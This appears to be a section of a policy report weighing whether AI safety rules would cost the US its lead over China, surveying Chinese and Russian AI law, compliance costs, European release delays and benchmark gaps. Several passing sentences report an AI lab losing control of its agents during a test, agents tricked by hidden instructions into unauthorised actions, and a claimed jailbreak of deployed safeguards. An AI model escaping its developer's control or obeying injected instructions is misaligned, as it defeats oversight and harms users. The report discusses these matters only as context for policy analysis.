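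A stag hunt ought to be easier for governments than for strangers online, because governments can talk, inspect and sign agreements. But changes of leader and secrecy make it harder, and governments often cannot see what their own country's laboratories are doing, which adds to the difficulty.

These models fit the EU and the UK worst, because every player in them has its own developer in the race. They leave out countries that have no developer but would share in the disaster. In the first model's terms, such a country has no lead to protect. It can only try to raise the safety level of whoever wins, and it has more to fear from enmity between the front-runners than from either of them winning.

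## What rules bind AI developers in China and Russia

The outcomes of most of the models above depend on whether a rival holds back. China has had binding national rules on AI since 2022, and a company launching a chatbot must meet more requirements there than in the US. American opponents of regulation, including Eric Schmidt, tend to assume instead that nothing makes Chinese developers hold back. Russia adopted its first AI law only in July 2026, and the law requires very little of anyone.

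### Launching a chatbot in China

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. Its filing rules cover generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any popular chatbot.

Before launch, the developer must vet its training data and test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

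The developer then files the algorithm with the CAC's central office and the generative service with a provincial one, a system that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company that only builds an application on somebody else's filed model only has to register with a local office. Once a product is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*).

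Over four years, each new rule has added to these duties. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out most of the sequence.

| In force from | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File the algorithm and disclose how it is used |
| 10 January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Label the content and verify users' identities |
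| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Vet training data, moderate output, handle complaints |
| 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's data |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like companions | Assess safety before launch, protect minors, limit dependence |

The July 2026 rules, which the CAC issued with four other agencies, apply to services that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and intervene when someone seems suicidal. They must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules do not cover work assistants, customer service or scientific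 research. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) suggests that large companies took the rules seriously enough to withdraw products.

### Are the rules enforced?

Companies do file their services with the CAC. Its register held 64 generative AI services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 796 two months later. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek, one of the developers most often named as America's rivals, among the companies with filed services.

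A register of successful filings doesn't show how often the regulator refuses one or how many developers give up. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* judges that AI enforcement intensified greatly in the last two months of 2025, but part of its evidence is the addition of 73 filed services, which measures compliance rather than enforcement. Sheehan provides better evidence, writing that some companies waited several months for approval after the 2023 rules took effect, and that others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial AI instead.

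Under the July 2026 rules, the highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a provider's violation endangers life or health and does harm. That amount would be negligible for a company as large as Alibaba. An order to stop offering the service, which the same rules allow in serious cases, would be a much greater penalty.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

The CAC tests whether a chatbot will embarrass the Communist Party or break Chinese content law, so a model could pass and still help someone build a biological weapon. According to Sheehan, the first purpose of the 2023 rules was to keep generative AI inside the country's censorship system. Later rules also cover psychological harm and job losses. Very little of this is safety regulation of the kind that matters for the race argument.

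The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that China's earlier rules mainly covered content, algorithms and data, with little on autonomous agents, and that three regulatory developments in July 2026, on ethics, agents and human-like AI, were meant to fill the gap. The risks she lists for agents are stolen passwords, leaked company data and hidden instructions that trick an agent into doing something its user never authorised. These are real security problems, and a regulator that learns to deal with them will be better prepared for worse ones. But addressing them falls far short of a legal duty to find out whether a model can attack a power grid or evade its developer's control.

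The rules also apply mainly once a model is offered to the public. The 2023 measures cover public services and exempt research and development that stays inside a company or institute. Latham & Watkins reads the July 2026 rules as probably excluding internal use too. A Chinese laboratory that lost control of its agents during a test, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, would not have broken a rule about launching chatbots, though it might have broken ordinary computer-crime law. Ethics measures issued in March 2026 come closest to regulating research itself. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up review committees, and require outside experts to review some projects that affect behaviour, emotions or health.

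China addresses catastrophic AI risk mostly through guidance and promises. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The framework discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it doesn't require developers to test for either. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside the leading American developers.

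The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done some of China's most detailed work on testing frontier models. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets warning levels and upper limits for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models for these dangers. But it is a research institute and has no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

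China's commercial laboratories publish less than their best American counterparts. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did two American companies, Meta and xAI. The index rewards disclosure, so a laboratory that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. The grades are also nearly a year old. Still, the gap between the careful American companies and the other American ones seems about as wide as any gap between the two countries.

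Rival developers therefore face rules on public chatbots but few on catastrophic risk. The implications for Western regulation depend on the rule. China has a rough equivalent of a duty to test models before release, which causes a similar kind of delay although the tests cover different subjects. It has no equivalent of a ceiling on training compute. US federal law also doesn't create the contrast with unregulated rivals that opponents of regulation have in mind, since the testing programme that Trump created by executive order in June 2026 is voluntary, and the binding duties on American developers come from a few states.

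### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan thinks the history of the Chinese rules answers the race argument. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to grow. Chinese companies then had to meet requirements that their American competitors didn't face, and that were far stricter than anything in Trump's June order. Over the same period they largely caught up, which shouldn't have happened if regulation held companies back as much as its opponents believe.

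He argues that capital, research talent and compute decide who leads in AI, and doesn't claim that the rules helped. He thinks regulation gets so much attention because it is the part governments can control. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. American companies regained some of their advantage in the past year because their greater wealth and computing power began to make a difference.

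Testimony to a House committee in April 2026 fits this account. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said that Chinese laboratories were held back by limited compute, which American export controls restrict, and limited money (Chan 2026). Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Chan did not list Chinese regulation among the constraints. He was also less impressed than Sheehan by China's progress in catching up, and put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

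If Sheehan is right, rules of this kind barely raise the chance of being overtaken. There are three serious replies.

Beijing softened the rules before they could do much damage to developers. The draft of April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final text, issued three months later, only asked them to take effective measures to improve it, and added the exemption for research. According to Sheehan, the regulations left details to technical standards that companies helped to write, and years of meetings with developers made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". The register grew almost fivefold in 2024, while Chinese models were catching up. That could mean that the rules never mattered much, or that companies did well once the regulator stopped delaying them.

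Sheehan sees this flexibility as the lesson. China wrote narrow rules quickly and revised them as it learned, and he would like American regulators to get the same direct experience of the technology. His answer is fair, but it implies that rigid rules might have been more burdensome. American agencies may also find this approach hard to copy, because companies can sue them over rules that change in private meetings.

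A harder objection for Sheehan to answer is that the rules leave much unregulated. They delay a model's release but not the training of its successor. We can therefore learn a good deal from China's experience about testing before release, which most American proposals involve, but almost nothing about a moratorium or a limit on compute.

Companies can also succeed despite burdensome rules. Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without the rules, and the ones that gave up on generative AI in 2023 don't appear in any comparison of leading models. Being behind may also have hidden some of the harm, because Chinese companies could copy the leaders, while a leader delayed by the same number of months would have nobody to copy. Chan credits Chinese laboratories with genuine innovations but thinks they probably stayed close through smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and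 distillation of American models.

These objections narrow Sheehan's claim, but it is still useful. Heavy requirements on public release didn't prevent China from coming within months of the frontier with less money and fewer chips than the US. Anyone who argues that a lighter testing rule would make the US lose its lead has to explain why American companies, which have more money and chips, would cope worse.

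### Russia's first AI law

Until 2026 Russia relied mainly on voluntary promises and exemptions from existing rules. Large companies, including the state bank Sber and the search company Yandex, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021. A 2020 law created experimental legal regimes, which let the government suspend particular rules for companies testing driverless vehicles and other new technology.

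A much stricter bill was circulating in the spring of 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, it would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal bodies to check the security of "trusted" models. The newspaper Vzglyad reported that a system would have to be shut down at once if it threatened life, health or state security. The March draft did not apply to defence, state security, emergencies or law enforcement unless another federal law extended it to them.

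Most of this was gone by the summer. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the June version covered only large general-purpose models and dropped the "trusted" category. The law firm Denuo (2026) noted that a ban on cross-border AI was also gone. On 26 July, Vladimir Putin signed what remained as Federal Law 243-FZ.

The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is a low threshold, since one Chinese model Yandex has used has 235 billion. But only developers of "sovereign" or "national" models must secure them, write operating rules and keep technical documents, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). A sovereign model is Russian at every stage, while a national one may use foreign open-source components. Developers want these labels because they bring state support and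 access to government data. A military developer that doesn't seek either label has none of these duties, whether or not the final law kept the draft's exemption.

Even those duties start only on 1 March 2027, and the authorities have yet to set penalties for breaking them, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Foreign models remain legal, although the government may require Russian ones in sensitive state systems. As in China, the state mainly checks models' output. Draft by-laws published in November 2026 add a review before a model gets its label. Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would check the model against the law and the "cultural context", and the security agencies would have to agree.

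Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software group InfoWatch, complained that the bill was "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and would entrench Sber and Yandex. Putin had made a Russian version of the race argument the previous November, when, according to tportal's *Rusija kasni za SAD-om i Kinom, ali ne odustaje*, he warned that too much regulation could hold back development.

### Russian models and Russian chips

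Russia is closer than China to being an unregulated rival, but it hardly competes at the frontier of AI. When Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the information policy committee in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, presented Russia's AI law, he named three countries in the AI race: China, the US and Russia. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) compared that claim with the models Russian companies offer.

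Most leading Russian AI models are built on Chinese ones. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe ran tests and found that the main models from Yandex, T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the retailer Wildberries all build on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex confirms this in its documentation and says that starting from Qwen's weights takes about a tenth of the time that training from scratch would. Sber's GigaChat is the exception, though its developers acknowledge DeepSeek's V3 as an inspiration. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks in the newspaper's tests.

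Money and hardware explain much of this. IntelliNews estimates that all Russian developers together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 250 times as much, although their total includes buildings and other equipment. One xAI campus outside Memphis has about as much power as all of Russia's data centres.

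Russia also cannot easily buy more computing power. Large Russian models run on American chips that importers bring in without the makers' consent, according to Tatar-inform's *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* (2026), and that trade has shrunk from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese chip-makers serve their domestic customers first. Russia's own AI chips are due around 2029 or 2030 and already trail Nvidia's current products. Utilities around Moscow are also refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

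A Western safety rule that delayed American developers by a few months would not give Russia the lead, because Russia's general-purpose AI depends mostly on what Alibaba and DeepSeek choose to publish. Russia competes in military use, where a cheap drone running a modest model can matter more than having a frontier model.

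## What safety rules cost in money and time

China's developers met strict requirements for public chatbots and still came within months of the best American models. Their experience doesn't settle how much money or time a given Western rule would take from developers, which is the subject of the race argument's second premise. A rule can impose a fixed expense, delay a release, reduce sales or reduce research, but only the last directly slows progress in capability. A fixed expense hardly matters to a company that spends billions, though it may put a small one out of business.

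### Disclosure

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of California's disclosure law, lists the duties of large developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report before releasing each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

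The analysis puts the law's expected cost to the state's Department of Justice at about $2 million a year but gives no figure for companies. The closest official estimate comes from a federal proposal under Biden to make developers report on advanced models every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* divides that among the 15 companies the bureau thought the rule might cover, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for lawyers in a separate study, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

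Three trade groups told the bureau that its estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable. Congress's auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, in the version on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, checked official estimates by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. For a Californian privacy rule, two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, against an official 120. The chatbots' answers are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because even $815,500 a year is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company with full duties under SB 53.

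The cost of disclosure is therefore small and nearly fixed. Disclosure could also give companies a reason to promise less, since a company that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### Testing before release

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, which contained the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. The draft required internal tests, outside experts, technical documents and a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules, assumed that each model would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months.

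| Training compute | Investment per model | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The percentages look small partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again. For a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4, compliance costs about €1 million, or 0.22 per cent of a €457 million investment. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. The compliance cost is between 2 and 3 per cent of that sum.

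Some other estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) quotes one from 2021 that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system, though the second figure is lower than the Future Society's totals. A few hundred thousand euros is a heavy burden for a hospital-software company but trivial for Google. The final Act also differs from the draft, and the European Commission has warned that late appointments of national authorities and missing technical standards could raise compliance costs significantly.

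These estimates all leave out delay, which is probably the largest cost. The Future Society expects internal tests to last three months for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one, but it counts only the salaries. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month. If it lost a tenth of its revenue during a five-month delay, it would lose about $21 million, roughly fifteen times what the tests and paperwork cost. It can avoid most of that loss by testing during development, unless the law makes it wait for a regulator's answer.

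### Alexander's estimate

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander tries to work out how such costs would affect the American position. He considers SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mostly require companies to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for abilities that could cause mass casualties.

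He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, and guesses their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to that. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and tracking of chips' locations, which he expects campaigners to ask for next.

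Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much total compute as China. If training costs rise by 2 per cent and the budget stays the same, the largest run America can afford would be about 9.8 times the size of China's largest (10 / 1.02). With a 1 per cent increase, it would be about 9.9 times as large.

The cost of training is the least reliable number here. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Forecasts in this field have been too high before. In 2024 Dario Amodei expected that year's frontier models to cost about $1 billion and the next generation about $10 billion. Part of the gap between estimates may come from accounting, since the lower ones tend to count the cost of chips only for the part of their working life that a run uses.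 Still, Alexander's figures could be too high by a factor of ten or more.

The effect depends on whether the cost of staff, complexity and delay stays at his 1 per cent for training runs of any price. If it is instead a fixed $250 million, which is 1 per cent of $25 billion, it is a much larger share of the cost of a cheaper run.

| Cost of training | Advantage after $25 million of testing | Advantage after $250 million of total burden |
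|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 9.99 | 9.9 |
| $3 billion | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| $1 billion | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| $500 million | 9.5 | 6.7 |

The bottom right-hand corner is an extreme case, because a burden of $250 million on a $500 million project would mean hundreds of extra staff or a very long delay. The testing-only column is more realistic, and it supports Alexander's main point even if training costs a fiftieth of his figure. Smaller developers could face a larger proportional increase. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, so a $25 million testing programme would add a quarter to that cost. SB 53 doesn't require a programme of that size, and it requires only a shorter report from developers below the revenue line.

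### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist on technology and economics, agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objects that the calculation works only if a company can separate safety work from everything else it does. In practice, engineers wait for sign-offs, lawyers join meetings and projects take longer. He points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 per cent. He also wonders whether the most gifted young researchers would join a laboratory with more compliance work.

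Krishnan is right that speed matters more than money. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 11 per cent a month, so a one-month delay to training would outweigh Alexander's 2 per cent several times over. Alexander's unnamed insiders did include delay in their estimate, but they were guessing about rules that were not yet in force.

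The Facebook example is weaker than it looks. Krishnan gives the size of the legal department but doesn't measure how much it slows anything down, and he admits that the lawyers also prevent harm. Facebook hired many of them to handle privacy, competition and advertising law across the world, a much wider task than testing a few models a year.

His argument that safety work can't be separated also suggests that safety laws add less cost than they might seem to. Much of the work, he writes, is ordinary engineering that stops a model from making things up or misbehaving, and a company that wants customers would do it anyway. Only the extra work a law requires counts as its cost. If a laboratory already tests whether its models help with biological weapons, a law requiring those tests adds little more than the cost of a report.

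Krishnan also warns that rules grow. Regulators of finance, aviation and medicines started with sensible safeguards and kept adding to them, and China has added to its AI rules every year or so since 2022. The record elsewhere is more mixed, and legislators can evidently loosen rules as well as tighten them. In America, SB 53 followed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation. On a $1 billion training run that is $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. In Brussels, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, including those on AI, and claimed the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 (European Commission's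 *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025)).

Alexander's conclusion therefore holds for disclosure and for tests that a company can run during development, and Krishnan himself accepts that most current proposals don't yet do serious damage. But it doesn't hold for a rule that makes developers wait before they train. Alexander left a moratorium out of his estimate because most people who want one want China to stop too, and he granted that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially. A limit on development delays a laboratory by the length of the pause, minus the time it saves by doing useful work in the meantime.

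### Late releases in Europe

The best measured evidence of how rules affect when products are released comes from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares EU and UK release dates with those in the US and gives the most likely reason for each delay, based on public sources. In the EU, 11 per cent of releases came late or never, compared with 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest share in the EU, at about 26 per cent.

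The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies may use personal data, including for training. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the study was a limited test of the Act, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the data ended. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

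The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The one case in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, which ranked first when Anthropic's web app arrived there 71 days late. Developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start. The UK had no such case. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market.

Assistants and other AI products have faced longer delays in the EU than the models they run on. According to TechRepublic, Meta's AI chatbot reached WhatsApp and Instagram in the EU 18 months after the US, and Google's AI search summaries arrived with a nine-month delay. By October 2026, Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots assistant had all launched in the US but largely not in the EU (Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026)).

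Companies that withhold AI products from the EU rarely cite safety law as the reason. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that it says would force it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices (TechRound). Meta withheld a model that handles images and sound, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta's Next Major AI Models*). Companies lobbying against a law have an interest in blaming it, so these explanations warrant some caution. Apple has also kept the new Siri out of China while it "works through regulatory requirements" (ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*), though people who make the race argument treat China as the place without rules.

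The GDPR evidence applies only in part to safety rules, because a privacy law can make the training data itself unlawful, while a duty to test for dangerous abilities doesn't. The comparison with Britain is more useful because the UK has broadly similar data protection law but fewer delays, which GovAI's researchers attribute to gentler enforcement and quicker guidance on how the law applies to language models. A vague safety rule with large fines could well make companies delay launches in the same way. But European customers are the ones who wait. An American developer that launches late in Paris loses some sales there but keeps its model, staff and chips.

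### Interruptions in the United States

American developers also lost time at home in 2026, even though no federal law covered frontier models. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. It later released a more guarded version, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claim that the safeguards could be bypassed (CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026)). OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. The announcement, as quoted by the software company Proton, promised a broader release but set no date.

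Companies can plan for a legal deadline more easily than for an open-ended wait of this kind. If a statute gave officials 30 days to test a model, a company would at least know when it could start selling. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

These cases are also some evidence of what a late release costs. Anthropic chose to keep its strongest model from most customers while competing with OpenAI, so it presumably thought it could afford the lost sales. But a laboratory can restrict a release and still train a successor, so the cases are weak evidence of what a pause in research would cost.

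### Does regulation explain Europe's weakness?

Opponents of safety rules often point to Europe as a warning. Krishnan writes that if AI stays an ordinary technology, "Losing means we're Europe". The EU regulated early and has very little frontier AI. One of the top 64 language models is European, according to The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026).

Money is an obvious alternative explanation. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $21 billion in Europe, a nearly fourteenfold difference, according to Stanford University figures reported by the Chinese news site Guancha. Access to electricity and data centres is another possible explanation. *Europe vs the US* (Rama, 2026) reports that electricity costs more than twice as much in Europe as in the US, and that the US has more data-centre capacity than the next 14 countries combined.

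The EU is also divided into 27 national administrations. It wants to put €30 billion into seven very large computing centres, but in October 2026 it postponed the deadline for bids a second time because governments needed longer to approve their budgets. Sixteen member states had not formally appointed an authority to supervise AI more than a year after the deadline for doing so. These delays slow the building of data centres and leave companies unsure who will enforce the law.

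Regulation does not seem to be the main reason Europe lags in AI. Most European rules bear on products and personal data, so they should hold back the use of AI most, but that is not where the gap is widest. A European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 EU companies and 800 American ones found that 67 per cent of the EU companies and 71 per cent of the American ones used generative AI (Világgazdaság's *Amerika már kaszál a mesterséges intelligenciával, Európa csak próbálkozik* (2026)). Rama, who works with data from the payments company Stripe, also finds that the differences almost disappear among the businesses and consumers who use AI, while Europe trails badly in infrastructure and models.

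Some of the survey's results are less favourable to regulation. Among companies that used AI, 35 per cent of American ones said they already saw its main benefits, compared with 21 per cent of European ones. American companies were also more likely to invest heavily in adopting existing technology of any kind (44 per cent against 20). Privacy and employment rules may partly explain these differences.

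Regulation could also have contributed to the shortage of capital, if investors expected strict laws and put their money elsewhere, and these figures can't rule that out. But the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, when American companies had already been far ahead for years. The UK, which is outside the Act, has no leading developer either. Safety regulation is at most a small part of the explanation, though broader European digital law may explain more.

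### Rules that help the country that adopts them

Alexander thinks safety rules are cheap. He also thinks it is too early to know whether they slow America down at all relative to China, since some might widen America's lead.

His clearest example is security, since a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't need to train its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that nearly all the frontier AI laws and proposals it examined require some protection of weights. Such rules can slow research if engineers have to work on isolated machines or ask for access. Krishnan replies that laboratories already guard weights worth billions, and that theft doesn't seem to drive Chinese progress. The accusations of September 2026 partly support him, since they concerned distillation, which better-guarded weights wouldn't stop. SB 53 also only requires developers to describe their security, not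 to meet a standard. A stronger rule would be more like insurance against a single theft that wiped out the lead.

Tracking chips to reduce smuggling could matter more. Alexander quotes projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If location checks stopped even a modest part of that smuggling, the gain in the US's relative compute would easily outweigh a 2 per cent rise in training costs.

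He also argues that a light rule now may prevent a harsh one later. After a serious accident, legislators could impose harsh rules on AI, as they did on aviation after 11 September 2001. The order against Mythos and Fable 5 followed a claimed jailbreak, without any catastrophe, so the danger of a sudden reaction is more than hypothetical.

Suppose an accident would lead to a year's ban on new models. A testing rule that delays progress by one week would, on average, save at least as much time as it takes if it lowered the probability of such an accident by about 2 percentage points or more. A rule that delays progress by a month would have to lower it by about 8 points. Alexander supposes that regulation might halve the chance of a near-term catastrophe. The one-week rule would then be worth having if the chance was at least about 4 per cent to begin with, and the one-month rule if it was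 at least about 17 per cent. He gives no evidence for the halving, and a rule that mainly produces documents would probably achieve much less.

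## How large the American lead is and how much a slowdown would use up

Whether a delay of a week or a month matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. His figure agrees with most measurements, but his conclusion also depends on how fast China would advance if the US slowed down.

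### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the lead by giving many models the same tests and checking the age of the American model that China's best now matches. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. NDTV reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models released earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose chip projections Alexander used, relies on the historical trend for Chinese and open-weight models combined.

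Three other estimates of the American lead date from the last months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range that it attributes to researchers in general, and 80,000 Hours gives a single figure for dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports how far Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails on Epoch's index.

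| Measure | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, leading Chinese models | since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| British government tests, open-weight models | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| British government tests, open-weight models | 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Historical trend, Chinese and open-weight models | August 2026 | about 8 |
| Researchers' general estimate | autumn 2026 | 3 to 6 |
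| Dozens of tests together | late 2026 | 6.5 |
| Capabilities Index, GLM-5.3 alone | November 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Comparing any single pair of models gives only a rough estimate of the lead. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On those scores DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The American frontier was rising by about one point a month at the time, so that range equals about six months of progress. An average over several years is more reliable, though it may hide a trend.

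The British results suggest that the gap has narrowed, and so does Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which War on the Rocks cites. It reports that the American advantage on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Nobody can convert that percentage into months. Two models that both answer everyday questions well will get similar votes, even if one is much better at a long programming job. Ahmed reports a far wider gap in November 2026, 65 points against 47, on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

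The choice of test also matters when judging a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked level with the American frontier on some benchmarks when it came out in July 2026, but scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, doubts that it was. Developers can train towards well-known tests, which closes the gap on those tests faster than elsewhere.

### Hidden models and future gaps

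Epoch dates each model from its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The newsletter ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which outsiders can do little to check.

All these figures except the allowance for hidden models are backward-looking. A lag of seven months means that China's best model is about as good as America's best was seven months ago. China will take seven months to match today's best American model only if it keeps up its pace. In August 2026, IFP forecast that Chinese organisations would have wide access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the US around four months to prepare for the new risks. Ahmed's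 headline figure, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, is also a projection.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot has released a major model every six months. If a new model is five months behind the leading American models at release, the gap will grow to almost eleven months just before the next release, unless another Chinese developer has released something better in the meantime. This may explain some of the difference between Epoch's minimum gap of four months and its maximum of 14.

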